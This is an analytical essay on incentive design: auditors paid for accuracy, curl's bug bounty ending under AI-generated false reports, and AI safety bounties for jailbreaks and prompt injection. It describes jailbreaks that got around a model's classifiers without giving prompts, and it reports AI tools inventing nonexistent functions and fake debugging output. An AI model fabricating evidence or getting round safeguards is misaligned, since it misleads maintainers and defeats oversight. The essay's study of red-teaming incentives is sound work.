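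The accuracy bonus started a year after the other reforms, which offers some evidence about its effect. Auditors in the reformed system were already reporting higher pollution in the first year, so the bonus can't explain the whole improvement. Their readings fell during that year, probably because plants were cleaning up, and then rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. Readings at the other plants stayed flat.

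The bonus is a plausible cause of the jump, but at the same time the researchers also showed auditors how accurate their first-year readings had been and reassigned them to plants. Using the same method, the 2012 draft also estimates that the share of readings auditors reported as within the limit rose by 7 points when the bonus began, although more truthful reports should have lowered it. Duflo and colleagues thought their adjustment for trends worked poorly for this yes-or-no measure, and the published paper leaves the result out.

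The researchers advised the regulator to adopt random assignment, fixed fees and second measurements, but their advice left out the bonus. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for the whole package and much weaker evidence for paying auditors for accuracy.

### Measurements that someone can repeat

Paying auditors for accuracy requires a second reading that is cheap and more trustworthy than the first. In Gujarat, a college could return within days and sample the same chimney with the same equipment. These second measurements cost about $180 per plant a year. Duflo and colleagues put the total cost of the reform at around $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They call these figures tentative. They had to value the pollution using charges levied in China and Colombia.

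A second reviewer of a hospital admission can only give another opinion and, like Medicare's independent checker, may make the same mistakes as the first. A bonus for agreeing with the checker can also discourage a reviewer from reporting a real violation that the checker would probably miss.

The checkers must be honest too. Checking fewer readings and attaching larger penalties to each would save money, but Duflo and colleagues warn that this makes bribery more attractive, since there are fewer checkers to bribe and each result matters more. They add that colleges and auditors might have begun to collude if the scheme had lasted longer than two years.

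Paying auditors for accuracy also does nothing about plants that file no report. Between 26% and 36% of plants in each group filed none in a given year. Some said the rules did not apply to them, but the dirtiest plants also had the most to gain from not filing.

### Random assignment without an accuracy bonus

Italy has also assigned auditors at random, on a much larger scale. Mayors chose the auditors who checked their towns' budgets until a 2011 reform introduced a random draw. Towns switched between 2012 and 2015, as their auditors' terms ended, so *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) could compare towns that had switched with those still waiting. Towns with randomly drawn auditors increased their budget surpluses by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mostly by collecting more property tax.

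These results suggest that independence can matter even without a bonus for accuracy. The effect was larger where the outgoing auditor was in a first term and could still hope that the mayor would reappoint them. But Vannutelli measured towns' finances, not the accuracy of auditors' reports, and the random draw also brought in many new auditors. In a later summary, Vannutelli reports larger effects where auditors had more expertise, so a random draw could do harm if it replaced knowledgeable auditors with independent but less capable ones.

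The reform was also hard to keep in place. In December 2019, large Italian towns regained the right to appoint the head of their audit committees.

J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat's regulator began requiring random assignment of auditors in 2015. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) adopted the same principle nationally in its Environment Audit Rules. However, the rules leave auditors' fees to later guidelines, and they list audits assigned by a project's owner among auditors' duties. If owners can use that clause to choose who carries out a required audit, auditors will again have reason to please them.

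## The curl bug bounty and the flood of false reports

Gujarat's auditors checked plants that researchers assigned to them, but in a software bug bounty, anyone can search a program for security flaws and report them. The program's makers pay for each flaw they confirm, and they pay more for serious ones. They pay nothing for a false report, but the sender usually loses nothing by submitting it.

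Software makers check a bug report before they pay for it, so a false report brings in no money, unlike a wrong Medicare denial that nobody appeals. False reports still led to the end of the bounty for curl, a free tool for transferring data that runs in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, ended the payments in January 2026 because the false reports, many of them AI-generated, were exhausting the people who had to check them.

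### Nearly seven years of reports

curl opened its bounty in April 2019 on HackerOne, a platform that handles reports for many such programmes. At first it paid a few hundred dollars per flaw out of donations. Later a sponsor, the Internet Bug Bounty, took over the payments. By 2024 a low-severity flaw earned about $500, a medium one $2,500 and a high one almost $5,000. In all, according to Stenberg, in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, researchers earned over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. The yearly counts below come from curl's *Project status dashboard*. "AI slop" is Stenberg's term for worthless reports that are obviously the work of AI.

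| Year | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Share confirmed | Marked as AI slop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 97 | 5 | 5% | – |
| 2020 | 60 | 6 | 10% | – |
| 2021 | 74 | 13 | 18% | – |
| 2022 | 81 | 23 | 28% | – |
| 2023 | 102 | 18 | 18% | 2 |
| 2024 | 86 | 11 | 13% | 6 |
| 2025 | 181 | 12 | 7% | 37 |
| January 2026 | 25 | 0 | 0% | 4 |

The last row stops at 25 January, when the team may still have been checking some reports. Stenberg says that fewer than 5% of reports were confirmed in 2025, slightly less than these counts imply.

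Precision was about as low in 2019 as in 2025, and AI can hardly have been the reason in 2019. In October 2024 Stenberg wrote that a promise of money naturally attracts "luck-seekers". Some ran an automatic scanner on curl's website and claimed a reward for the results, although the bounty covered only the software. About 65% of the first 477 reports described neither a vulnerability nor an ordinary bug. But the team could dismiss most of the worthless reports within minutes, and Stenberg still called the bounty a success.

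In 2025 the team received 95 more reports than in 2024 but confirmed only one more vulnerability. Even excluding obvious slop, the share of reports confirmed fell from 14% to 8%, so slop accounts for only part of the decline. Stenberg suspects that AI also misled many of the other reporters, and that they hid their use of it better. He also suggests that earlier researchers may have found the easy flaws, which would have lowered that share under any pay rule.

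### Why AI made false reports worth sending

In this case, s in the earlier formula is 1, because a false report always fails, and P is zero. A report is worth sending whenever p·f is greater than k, where p is the chance that the flaw is real, f is the reward and k is the cost of producing the report. Suppose someone spends $100 worth of time studying the code and writing up a possible flaw. For a $500 reward, the work pays only if p is above 20%. If AI can do the same work for $1, p only has to be above 0.2%.

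If a report costs $1 to produce and has a 1% chance of earning $500, it brings in $5 on average, a profit of $4. Someone who sends 100 such reports spends $100 and can expect one reward, with 99 false reports left for the maintainers, the developers who look after the project. In July 2025 Stenberg wrote that each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for half an hour to three hours each. Even at the low end, checking 99 false reports would take about 150 hours of the team's time. Most of the team worked on curl part-time, some perhaps for only three hours a week.

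AI also made false reports harder to recognise. Stenberg had foreseen this in 2024: "The better crap we get, the worse the problem gets." *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a talk in which he discussed a May 2025 report about HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's transfer protocol. The report included instructions for setting up a test and output from a debugging tool, and Stenberg spent far too long on it. The function it blamed did not exist in curl, and the debugging output was fake.

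Stenberg thinks many senders believed the AI and wanted to help, rather than gambling on a 1% chance. Someone who wrongly believes that a report has a 50% chance of success expects $250 from it on average, and would probably send it for a much smaller reward, or for none.

Other evidence suggests money was only part of the cause. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that their report numbers had stayed flat or fallen slightly over the past year. Stenberg could not explain why curl fared so much worse. At his talk, someone from a project that had never paid a bounty said its reports had increased by 600%. The curl team still blamed the reward, saying in its official notice that a bounty gave people "too strong incentives" to invent problems. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of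 AI slop* reproduces the notice.

### Declarations, bans and public shaming

Before ending the payments, Stenberg tried to make reporters take more care by adding a question to the submission form about whether they had used AI. Three or four people admitted it, and then the admissions stopped. Reporters had reason to expect more suspicion if they admitted using AI, and no penalty for lying. AI use was also the wrong thing to ask about, since a reporter could use AI and still check the result.

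He then banned people who sent slop. It's FOSS's *cURL Gets Rid of Its Bug Bounty Program Over AI Slop Overrun* (2026) dates the threat to May 2025 and notes that the reports kept coming. A banned reporter could open a new account the next day. HackerOne also lowered a reporter's reputation score when a project rejected a report as "not applicable". This mattered to experienced researchers with a reputation to protect, but a newcomer could abandon the account. Some reporters argued for a milder label that left their score intact, which took up more of the team's time.

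According to Stenberg, public ridicule worked somewhat better but did not stop the reports. Many of curl's reporters use pseudonyms, so shame has little effect on them.

### The deposit that curl did not try

Many people suggested a refundable deposit. A sender whose report costs $1 and has a 1% chance of success would lose a deposit D 99% of the time, so the average profit on the $500 reward would be $5 − $1 − 0.99·D. A deposit of $4.04 reduces this to zero. Larger rewards need larger deposits, as the table shows for reports with the same chance and cost.

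| Reward | Average profit without a deposit | Deposit that removes the profit |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $4 | $4.04 |
| $2,500 | $24 | $24.24 |
| $10,000 | $99 | $100 |

A deposit would cost a careful researcher little. Someone with an even chance of earning $10,000 would lose an average of $50 from a $100 deposit, against an expected reward of $5,000. But a beginner or someone in a poor country could struggle to raise the $100.

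These deposits remove the sender's profit but do not pay for the maintainers' time. If an hour of that time is worth $50, a false report that takes an hour and a half in total costs the project $75. At first, a deposit would also do little to deter people who wrongly trust the AI, because they expect to get the money back. They might become more careful after losing it a few times.

Stenberg decided that dropping the bounty was simpler than charging a fee to submit reports. Taking payments from all over the world and handling refunds and disputes would have given the team even more work, and HackerOne had no system for it. He also thought a fee would turn away some people with real flaws to report and seemed hostile for an open project. He did not rule out a fee in the future.

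### Why every report was critical

The top reward was $10,000, for a critical vulnerability. Brockmeier reports that Stenberg told his audience this was "why every report is labeled critical". Yet of the first 73 vulnerabilities the team confirmed, none was critical and only three were of high severity.

The bounty gave reporters a reason to make a flaw look worse, just as the English rewards for robbers gave people a reason to make an offence look worse. The curl team set the severity itself, so a reporter's own rating did not decide the payment. But a medium flaw paid about five times as much as a low one, so a reporter could gain a good deal by arguing for a higher rating and had only time to lose. Stenberg wrote in 2024 that researchers usually rated a flaw several degrees worse than the team did, and that settling the rating could take a lot of discussion.

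Researchers continued to exaggerate problems after the bounty payments ended. Since October 2026 the curl team has assessed low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg invites anyone to challenge the team's decisions. When people worried that a researcher might mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and publish it, he answered that it was "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem.

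Besides money, reporters may want credit for an entry in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. In December 2025 a researcher reported a bug that could matter only with a web address that the internet's naming system does not allow. curl fixed the bug but declined to list it as a vulnerability. The researcher appealed to MITRE, which settles such disputes, and MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times before siding with the project in June 2026. The bounty was still open when the report arrived, so money may also have been a motive. The appeal was free, and each enquiry took up the maintainers' time.

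### What the rewards had bought

The bounty also attracted people whom a small volunteer project could not have hired. By October 2024, 27 people had earned 69 rewards worth $84,260, with more than two-thirds of the money going to five of them. The most successful, Harry Sintonen, had found 25 vulnerabilities and earned $29,620. According to Stenberg, the best researchers knew both curl's code and the protocols it follows, and looked for places where the two differed. He expected the most valued reporters to keep helping without pay, but accepted in 2025 that the project might lose some professionals.

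Refusing all AI-assisted reports would not have solved curl's problem either, because AI tools were also helping to find real vulnerabilities. In his newsletter *Daniel's week* of 13 December 2025, Stenberg wrote that AI tools had helped to find all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. Two of the six new reports that week were clearly slop. In *A curl 2025 review*, Stenberg (2025) credits AI code analysers, mainly from ZeroPath and Aisle Research, with several hundred bug fixes. These tools can detect, for example, when a comment doesn't match the code beside it.

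### After the payments stopped

By May 2026, curl was paying no bounties but receiving more reports than ever. Stenberg put the rate at more than one a day in *The pressure*, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate.

Reports fell at first. But curl had also moved from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub on 1 February, so nobody could tell whether the lack of rewards or the change of platform had put people off. *Daniel's week* of 12 February 2026 mentions that slop had already arrived through GitHub. GitHub's system worked poorly for the team, and on 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards. The number of reports then rose well above its old level. The February drop was therefore either temporary or largely due to the move.

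The reports had also improved. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem, although almost every reporter now used AI. The team was confirming 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, slightly more than in 2024, and a larger share of the rest described real bugs.

Stenberg credits this to a change in tooling, not to the end of the bounty. When someone asked what curl had changed, he replied, posting as bagder: "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". People from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same trend. Better AI tools explain such a widespread change more easily than the end of curl's bounty does. The tools may also have corrected the honest reporters' mistake by giving them findings that were more often real.

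Finding real flaws had become easy too, so people no longer needed a reward to look for them. curl had published a total of 188 vulnerabilities by early May 2026 and 215 by early September, and was about to announce another 22 in October (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). That makes 49 in about five months, more than half as many as the bounty had produced in nearly seven years. The most serious of the 22 came from a researcher at the AI company Anthropic who used its new code scanner. Someone with a salary and a product to test hardly needs a bounty. The figures do not show how many more flaws people would have found if curl had still been paying.

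The team's workload did not fall when a larger share of reports proved correct. In 2025 the team received 169 reports that it did not confirm as vulnerabilities. At one report a day, with 15% to 16% confirmed, it would receive about 310 unconfirmed reports in a year. Many of these describe bugs worth fixing, but someone still has to read them. A confirmed vulnerability takes longer, because the team has to write a patch, work out which versions are affected and publish a warning. In May Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on security reports, and his wife was worried about his hours.

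Some correct reports were also of little use. AI tools tried strange combinations of curl's many options until something unexpected happened, and Stenberg complained that many of the vulnerabilities found this way had almost no chance of affecting anyone. curl's maintainers could not ignore these reports, because a researcher could request a CVE entry elsewhere. Each entry also makes work for security teams, who have to decide whether to update their copies of curl. A reporter can therefore have high precision while doing little to protect users.

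The team closed its inbox for the whole of July 2026. This kept false reports from taking up its time, but it also left any real flaws unreported for a month. Stenberg thought the break was possibly the project's best decision in a long while, and the backlog he had feared did not appear. According to *Daniel's week* of 8 August 2026, seven reports arrived in the first week after the break, and the team had confirmed one of them. From 26 October, curl asked people to report low and medium vulnerabilities in public so that outsiders could help assess and fix them. More serious reports stay private because attackers can read public ones too.

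### Suspensions, reputation limits and paid triage

Other programmes ran into trouble while curl's reports were improving. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that Bugcrowd, a large bounty platform, received more than four times its usual number of submissions over three weeks in March 2026, most of them false or poor. At the end of March, the Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid curl's rewards, stopped taking submissions. In April Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended its payments. heise online's *Due to AI* reports that Nextcloud now accepts AI-assisted findings only from people who have verified them by hand and can prove it with screenshots. This makes reporting more work without charging a fee, although AI can fake a screenshot just as it can fake debugging output.

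HackerOne's overall figures look less alarming. AI Directory, a website that summarises news about AI, reports that submissions there rose 76% in the year to March, while the share that were valid stayed at about 25%. Valid and false reports must therefore have increased at about the same rate, leaving companies on the platform with 76% more reports to check. Some companies responded with stricter background checks on reporters and with AI that sorts incoming reports.

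According to the software-security company Socket, HackerOne also limits how many reports people with poor reputations can submit and bars them from some private programmes. Socket describes a reporter who escaped the penalty by withdrawing a fake report as "not applicable" before curl could reject it. A larger gap is that people can easily open new accounts. Suppose a platform allows a new account two reports until a project confirms one of them. At an average profit of $4 a report, an account is worth about $8 to someone sending low-effort guesses, so the limit works if opening another account takes more than $8 worth of money or trouble. Background checks could be enough to exceed that amount. Stenberg has asked for platforms that can limit how often someone reports and require accounts to reach a certain age first.

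Another remedy is paid triage, in which someone earns a fee or salary for checking reports before they reach the maintainers. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest this division of work. curl's arrangement was less helpful, because the Internet Bug Bounty gave the project 20% of the money for each bounty paid and nothing for the maintainers' work on false reports.

A sponsor that budgets only for rewards will underestimate the cost of a bounty, because triage is expensive when precision is low. At $75 a report, checking everything curl received in 2025 would have cost about $1,130 for each confirmed vulnerability, more than twice the reward for a low-severity flaw. At spring 2026's higher precision, the figure would have been about $480.

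Automatic checks could reduce the work of triage. Stenberg says that poor AI-written code changes have caused curl little trouble because about 200 automated tests run on a proposed change before anyone needs to look at it. For security reports, he asks for a reproducer, a small program that the team can run to trigger the flaw. A reproducer is harder to fake than a screenshot because the team sees the result on its own machine.

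But a reproducer can't establish whether the behaviour is a vulnerability. In May 2026 someone scanned curl's code with Mythos, an Anthropic model then available only to selected organisations, and the scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, the curl team agreed that one was a vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were limitations that curl's documentation already described. Reproducers might have worked for all five, but a maintainer would still have had to decide which one deserved a warning.

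## Bounties for failures in AI systems

The curl team could run a reproducer and see the same flaw each time. Failures in AI models are harder to check, because a model can answer the same request differently from one run to the next and people often disagree about whether an answer breaks a rule. The company may also have no way to fix the problem.

Companies have only recently begun formally paying people who find such failures. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output, although Anthropic was already rewarding some invited researchers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now run bounties on their AI systems, but each pays for only some kinds of failure.

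### Failures that appear only sometimes

In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems, including prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that tricks someone else's AI agent into leaking data or doing harm. OpenAI (2026) requires a prompt injection attack to work at least 50% of the time. This threshold saves its staff from investigating flukes but also rules out some dangerous attacks. If 1,000 agents read a planted text that works 10% of the time, the attacker hijacks about 100 of them.

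A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, calls the 50% requirement far too high because a single successful attack can do serious damage. The post treats the requirement as applying to every safety report, but OpenAI's announcement sets it only for prompt injection. The post also quotes OpenAI's more flexible rule, which accepts less reliable attacks if the harm is great and the reporter can show that the result was not a fluke.

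A bounty rule based on an attack's success rate works only if the company also sets the number of trials. Suppose it runs each reported attack ten times and pays if at least five runs succeed. An attack that works 40% of the time has a 37% chance of passing, and one that works 60% of the time has a 17% chance of failing. If reporters run the ten trials themselves and submit the best of three batches, the weaker attack passes 75% of the time. With 100 trials and no second attempts, the chance of each error falls below 3%.

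Rare failures take more testing to find. A tester needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1% of them, and a bounty that requires a failure to occur in at least 50% of runs pays nothing for it. Yet a model that millions of people use would produce that failure many times a day.

### Disputes over what counts

In June 2026 Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests. Researchers at Amazon soon reported a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code that exploited one. After the US government learned of the report, it imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone.

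Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same code. Amazon's report was correct if any way around the safeguards counts as a violation, but arguably a false alarm if a jailbreak must give attackers something new. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the narrower standard, but others can repeat its tests on the weaker models, and government testers agreed that the safeguards were very strong.

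The industry had no common scale for such disputes, so Anthropic drafted one with several partners. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could learn of it. These scores combine into a level from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets level 0, whatever its other scores.

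Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have been serious, but the same output scores zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. If a company tied rewards to this scale, a researcher could work for months, then find that a newly released tool had made the result worthless.

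Some claims are wrong by any standard. In June 2026 a researcher published supposedly dangerous answers from Fable 5. Anthropic said that the model had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information from public sources, as Kovacs reported for the trade publication SecurityWeek.

### Correct reports without a fix

OpenAI's first bug bounty, opened in 2023, asked people to report safety problems with its models through a separate form, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. OpenAI reasoned that these problems were rarely individual bugs it could fix directly. Its 2026 safety bounty keeps part of this restriction. Outside the listed categories, OpenAI considers a report only if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This spares OpenAI from paying for reports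 of problems it can't fix, but it gives researchers little reason to report serious problems that nobody yet knows how to fix.

A fix can also cause new errors. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Jailbreak bounties pay people to find violations that a classifier misses, but none of the programmes discussed here pays anyone to find harmless requests that it wrongly blocks. The reports a company buys therefore only give it reasons to lower the flagging threshold, and it has to rely on user complaints for reasons to raise it.

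### Twitter's contest and the other bias bounties

In 2021, Twitter held the first public bounty for bias in an AI system, a one-week contest. Users had complained that its photo-cropping tool favoured white faces, and Twitter had confirmed problems and partly retired the tool. It then published the code and invited anyone with a HackerOne account to look for further harms. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) describes the rules.

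Entrants had to explain the harm, provide code that reproduced it and suggest a score for their entry. Four judges gave points for the type of harm, with more for harm from ordinary photographs than from doctored ones. They then raised the score for severity, the number of people affected, the quality of the evidence and other factors such as creativity. The winner received $3,500, three entrants received $1,000 each and another received $500. About 25 others received nothing, so the average was roughly $230 per entrant for up to a week's work.

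Ranking the entries meant Twitter didn't have to decide how bad a bias must be to count as a violation. Its costs were also fixed at $7,000 however many people entered. But a correct report could earn nothing because five others were better. The Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harmful AI, pointed out that the scoring also discouraged people from studying harms to small groups, such as trans people. It criticised Twitter for not publishing the winners' scores, which would have shown how the judges applied the rules.

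Submissions covered biases well beyond race and gender, and some came from people with no background in machine learning. A critic from the non-profit AlgorithmWatch replied that the cropping tool was relatively unimportant, while the algorithms that choose posts and target advertisements remained closed.

In a search in late 2024, Kucenko and colleagues found only five bias bounty programmes, all run by American organisations. The publicly disclosed prize pools ranged from $7,000 to $24,000. Twitter was the only company that had run a programme on its own AI tool. The largest pool came from the US Department of Defense, which asked the public to find bias in a chatbot and paid $250 to everyone who passed a qualifying round. The winner, Keith Hoodlet, found that the chatbot discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men. Kucenko and colleagues also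 repeat a warning that very large rewards could encourage superficial searching and more false reports, though none of the five programmes tested this.

An academic scheme by Globus-Harris and colleagues, which the survey describes, avoids both the disputes over judgment and the lack of a fix. A reporter identifies a group of people for whom a model performs badly and submits a better model for that group. The organiser tests the new model on data that reporters haven't seen. If the group makes up 5% of cases and the new model cuts the group's error rate from 30% to 20%, the overall error rate falls by half a percentage point. The organiser can base the reward on that gain.

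The test needs no panel of judges, and each report includes a correction. But the same improvement for a group one-tenth the size would earn one-tenth as much, so small groups again get less attention. The test also can't detect a bias if the data leave out the people it affects.

### What the AI companies pay for now

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each decide whether a report about their own systems qualifies for a bounty. Their current rules differ considerably in what they reward.

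| Programme | What earns a reward | Top reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, jailbreaks | A new jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions | $35,000 | Accepted applicants |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of company information, ways round account controls | $7,500 | The public |
| OpenAI, biology | One jailbreak that defeats a whole biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Accepted applicants |
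| Google, AI products | Harmful actions by AI, leaks of users' data and other security failures | $30,000 | The public |

Anthropic pays mainly for universal jailbreaks, which work on many dangerous questions. Its top reward rose from $15,000 in August 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025 (Anthropic, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025) and to $35,000 in 2026. In an early test of its classifiers, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got the model to answer all ten in detail, and nobody found one.

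In Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge in February 2025, 339 people held more than 300,000 chats with the model, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, another used a nearly universal one, and the other two each used several jailbreaks.

The strict definition makes sense if Anthropic mainly fears that someone will use its model to build a weapon, which takes answers to many questions. But a programme that pays only for universal jailbreaks reveals little about narrower ones. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day. The security company 0DIN, which published the count, had found 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 on Opus 4.8. Anthropic said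 two weeks later that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, which is consistent with 0DIN's count. 0DIN has a commercial interest in jailbreaks seeming common, but 11 is a minimum because the suspension of Fable 5 cut its testing short.

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty and runs private programmes for some of the most dangerous ones. In April, its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to get GPT-5.5 to answer five biosafety questions with a single jailbreak. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the biology programme permanent and doubled the reward. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI may pay smaller sums for partial successes.

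The public safety bounty has paid out little. Its top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The news site DIGIT counted two rewarded reports in the first few days, with an average payment of $500. By the time the forum post appeared later in 2026, six reports had been rewarded, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. According to the post, the most likely reason is that OpenAI's systems are mostly robust, but few people may know of the bounty, or OpenAI may be rejecting valid reports to save money. OpenAI doesn't publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting reports, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

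OpenAI's security bounty, which covers conventional software flaws, had rewarded 417 reports by the spring, though it had been running for three years. In November OpenAI raised the bounty's top payment to $172,000, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). That is about 23 times the top safety reward. Someone who can find both kinds of flaw has a clear financial reason to look for security flaws.

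### How Google's prices direct the search

Google pays more for reports of some AI failures than others. Particle News' *Google launches dedicated AI bug bounty with rewards up to $30,000* lists basic rewards of up to $20,000 for reporting flaws that let an attacker make an AI system take harmful actions, such as unlocking someone's front door. Reports of flaws that leak sensitive data earn up to $15,000, and reports of flaws that allow model theft or help with phishing earn up to $5,000. A novel and well-written report can earn more. Google also pays more for flaws in major products such as Search than for the same flaws in minor ones.

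The highest bounties attract the most effort, as happened with the English rewards for convicting robbers. Google pays about three times as much for finding a data leak as for finding a phishing flaw, so its bounties suit its users only if a data leak does about three times as much harm.

Google pays nothing for reports that a user got a model to produce forbidden content or that a model hallucinated (presented something false as fact). Google (2023) excluded both when it first extended its bounties to generative AI. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* repeated the exclusion, and the 2026 comparison on the forum found it still in force. Google directs people to an unpaid feedback channel instead. By October 2025, it had paid more than $430,000 over two years for reports about its AI products, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

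Google has a good practical reason for the exclusion. If a model gives a false answer to one question in a hundred, anyone can easily collect false answers, and Google would be paying for examples of a problem it already knows about. But the exclusion covers dangerous mistakes as well as trivial ones. A wrong drug dose can't earn a reward, even though it could do more harm than a leaked email, which can earn one.

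### Paying every finder, the first finder or by the hour

If a company pays for each failure, it has to decide when two reports describe the same one. In ordinary software, two reports are duplicates if they lead to the same faulty line of code, but ten differently worded prompts to an AI model might exploit one weakness or ten. A rule that readily counts reports as separate encourages people to submit small variations, while a stricter rule denies payment for some failures that are separate.

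Paying only the first finder limits the cost. Suppose n people search for a failure, each has an independent chance q of finding it, and the first to do so wins a reward R. If all are equally likely to be first, each earns on average

R × (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ) / n.

If a company offers a single $25,000 reward for finding a failure, and each searcher has a 10% chance of finding it, a lone searcher can expect to earn $2,500. The expected average falls to about $1,630 with ten searchers and $250 with 100, while the chance that somebody finds the failure rises from 10% to 65% and then to almost 100%. The company gets a thorough search for one payment, but skilled people may decide that their time is worth more elsewhere.

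Paying only the first finder also encourages people to report a result before checking that they can reproduce it, which leads to more false reports if there is no penalty for them. Companies sometimes relax this rule. Anthropic's February 2025 challenge advertised $30,000 for first finders but paid $55,000 across four teams.

Red-teamers, whom companies hire to attack their systems, usually earn a fee or salary regardless of what they find. OpenAI paid invited experts this way to test GPT-4 before its release. These testers don't need to exaggerate a failure to get paid, and a company can ask them to repeat a test hundreds of times or examine a subject where they will probably find nothing. At $50 an hour, the 3,000 hours in Anthropic's early test would have cost $150,000. Under a bounty, unsuccessful participants do much of that work unpaid.

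But a red-teamer on a fixed fee has less reason to search hard. One who hopes for another contract may also avoid embarrassing the client, as Gujarat's auditors did when factories chose them. A 2023 report on AI safety bounties by the research organisation Rethink Priorities lists avoiding such conflicts as an advantage of bounties. The advantage is smaller when the company being tested decides which reports to pay for.

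Rethink Priorities also describes a case where paid testers did better than a public contest. In 2022 OpenAI invited the public to report problems with ChatGPT and received 1,500 entries, of which 20 won $500 in credit for its models. One researcher thought that none of them taught OpenAI anything important and that internal red-teaming and outside audits had produced more useful examples. The researcher mostly blamed the contest's design and would in future ask each entrant for several examples of a single problem. Because the prizes were so small and the assessment is only one person's, the contest is weak evidence of how a well-paid bounty would perform.

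### When the search itself becomes dangerous

Rethink Priorities concluded that AI safety bounties were worth trying, at a cost of $50,000 to $500,000 per programme. It expected them to work less well than software bounties because AI failures are harder to fix quickly. It also doubted that they would remain worthwhile as AI systems became more capable.

Bounties for AI failures raise doubts because they pay people to make a system misbehave. A weak model might only write an offensive paragraph, but a more capable one might produce a working phishing campaign or copy itself to other computers. The method for causing the failure could also spread to people who want to misuse it. At some point, the expected harm from searching for failures could exceed the benefit of finding them first. Rethink Priorities thought it possible but unlikely that systems would reach that point, and recommended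 a yearly review of how much access outsiders should have.

Anthropic and OpenAI now restrict their biology bounties to approved applicants who sign non-disclosure agreements. This reduces the danger and keeps out mass AI-written reports like those that ended curl's bounty. But fewer people search, and those who do can't freely publish what they learn. Rethink Priorities had warned that secrecy could hide striking examples of AI failures from policymakers, including some that people would have found and published without a reward.

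It preferred a programme in which an independent organisation defines dangerous behaviour in advance and pays up to $1 million to anyone who produces it in a publicly available model. Taking the decision away from the developer would reduce the temptation to reject valid reports. The search would still be dangerous, since the largest rewards would go to people who got the most dangerous results.

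### Failures that nobody is paid to find

None of these programmes publishes an estimate of how many failures remain. OpenAI's six rewarded reports could mean that its products have few safety flaws or that few people looked for them. To tell which, readers would need OpenAI to publish at least how many people searched, for how long and what they tried.

Duplicate reports could help estimate how many failures remain unfound. Suppose two teams search the same model separately. The first finds 20 failures, the second finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first team found two-thirds of the second team's failures, so it may have found about two-thirds of all failures, which would make the total 30. Together the teams found 25, leaving about five. The true number is probably higher, because some failures are hard for anyone to find. Rethink Priorities notes that repeated reports also show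 which weaknesses are easiest to exploit. But people have little reason to submit duplicates if only the first finder earns anything.

Such an estimate would still cover only the failures that the teams were looking for. People who test a model outside a bounty's scope may face penalties as well as going unpaid. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that leading companies' terms of service prohibited much independent safety research, so a researcher could lose their account or face legal action. More than 350 researchers and advocates had signed a letter asking for protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* also proposed widening a US defence bounty, which covered only security flaws, to include unsafe behaviour by models.

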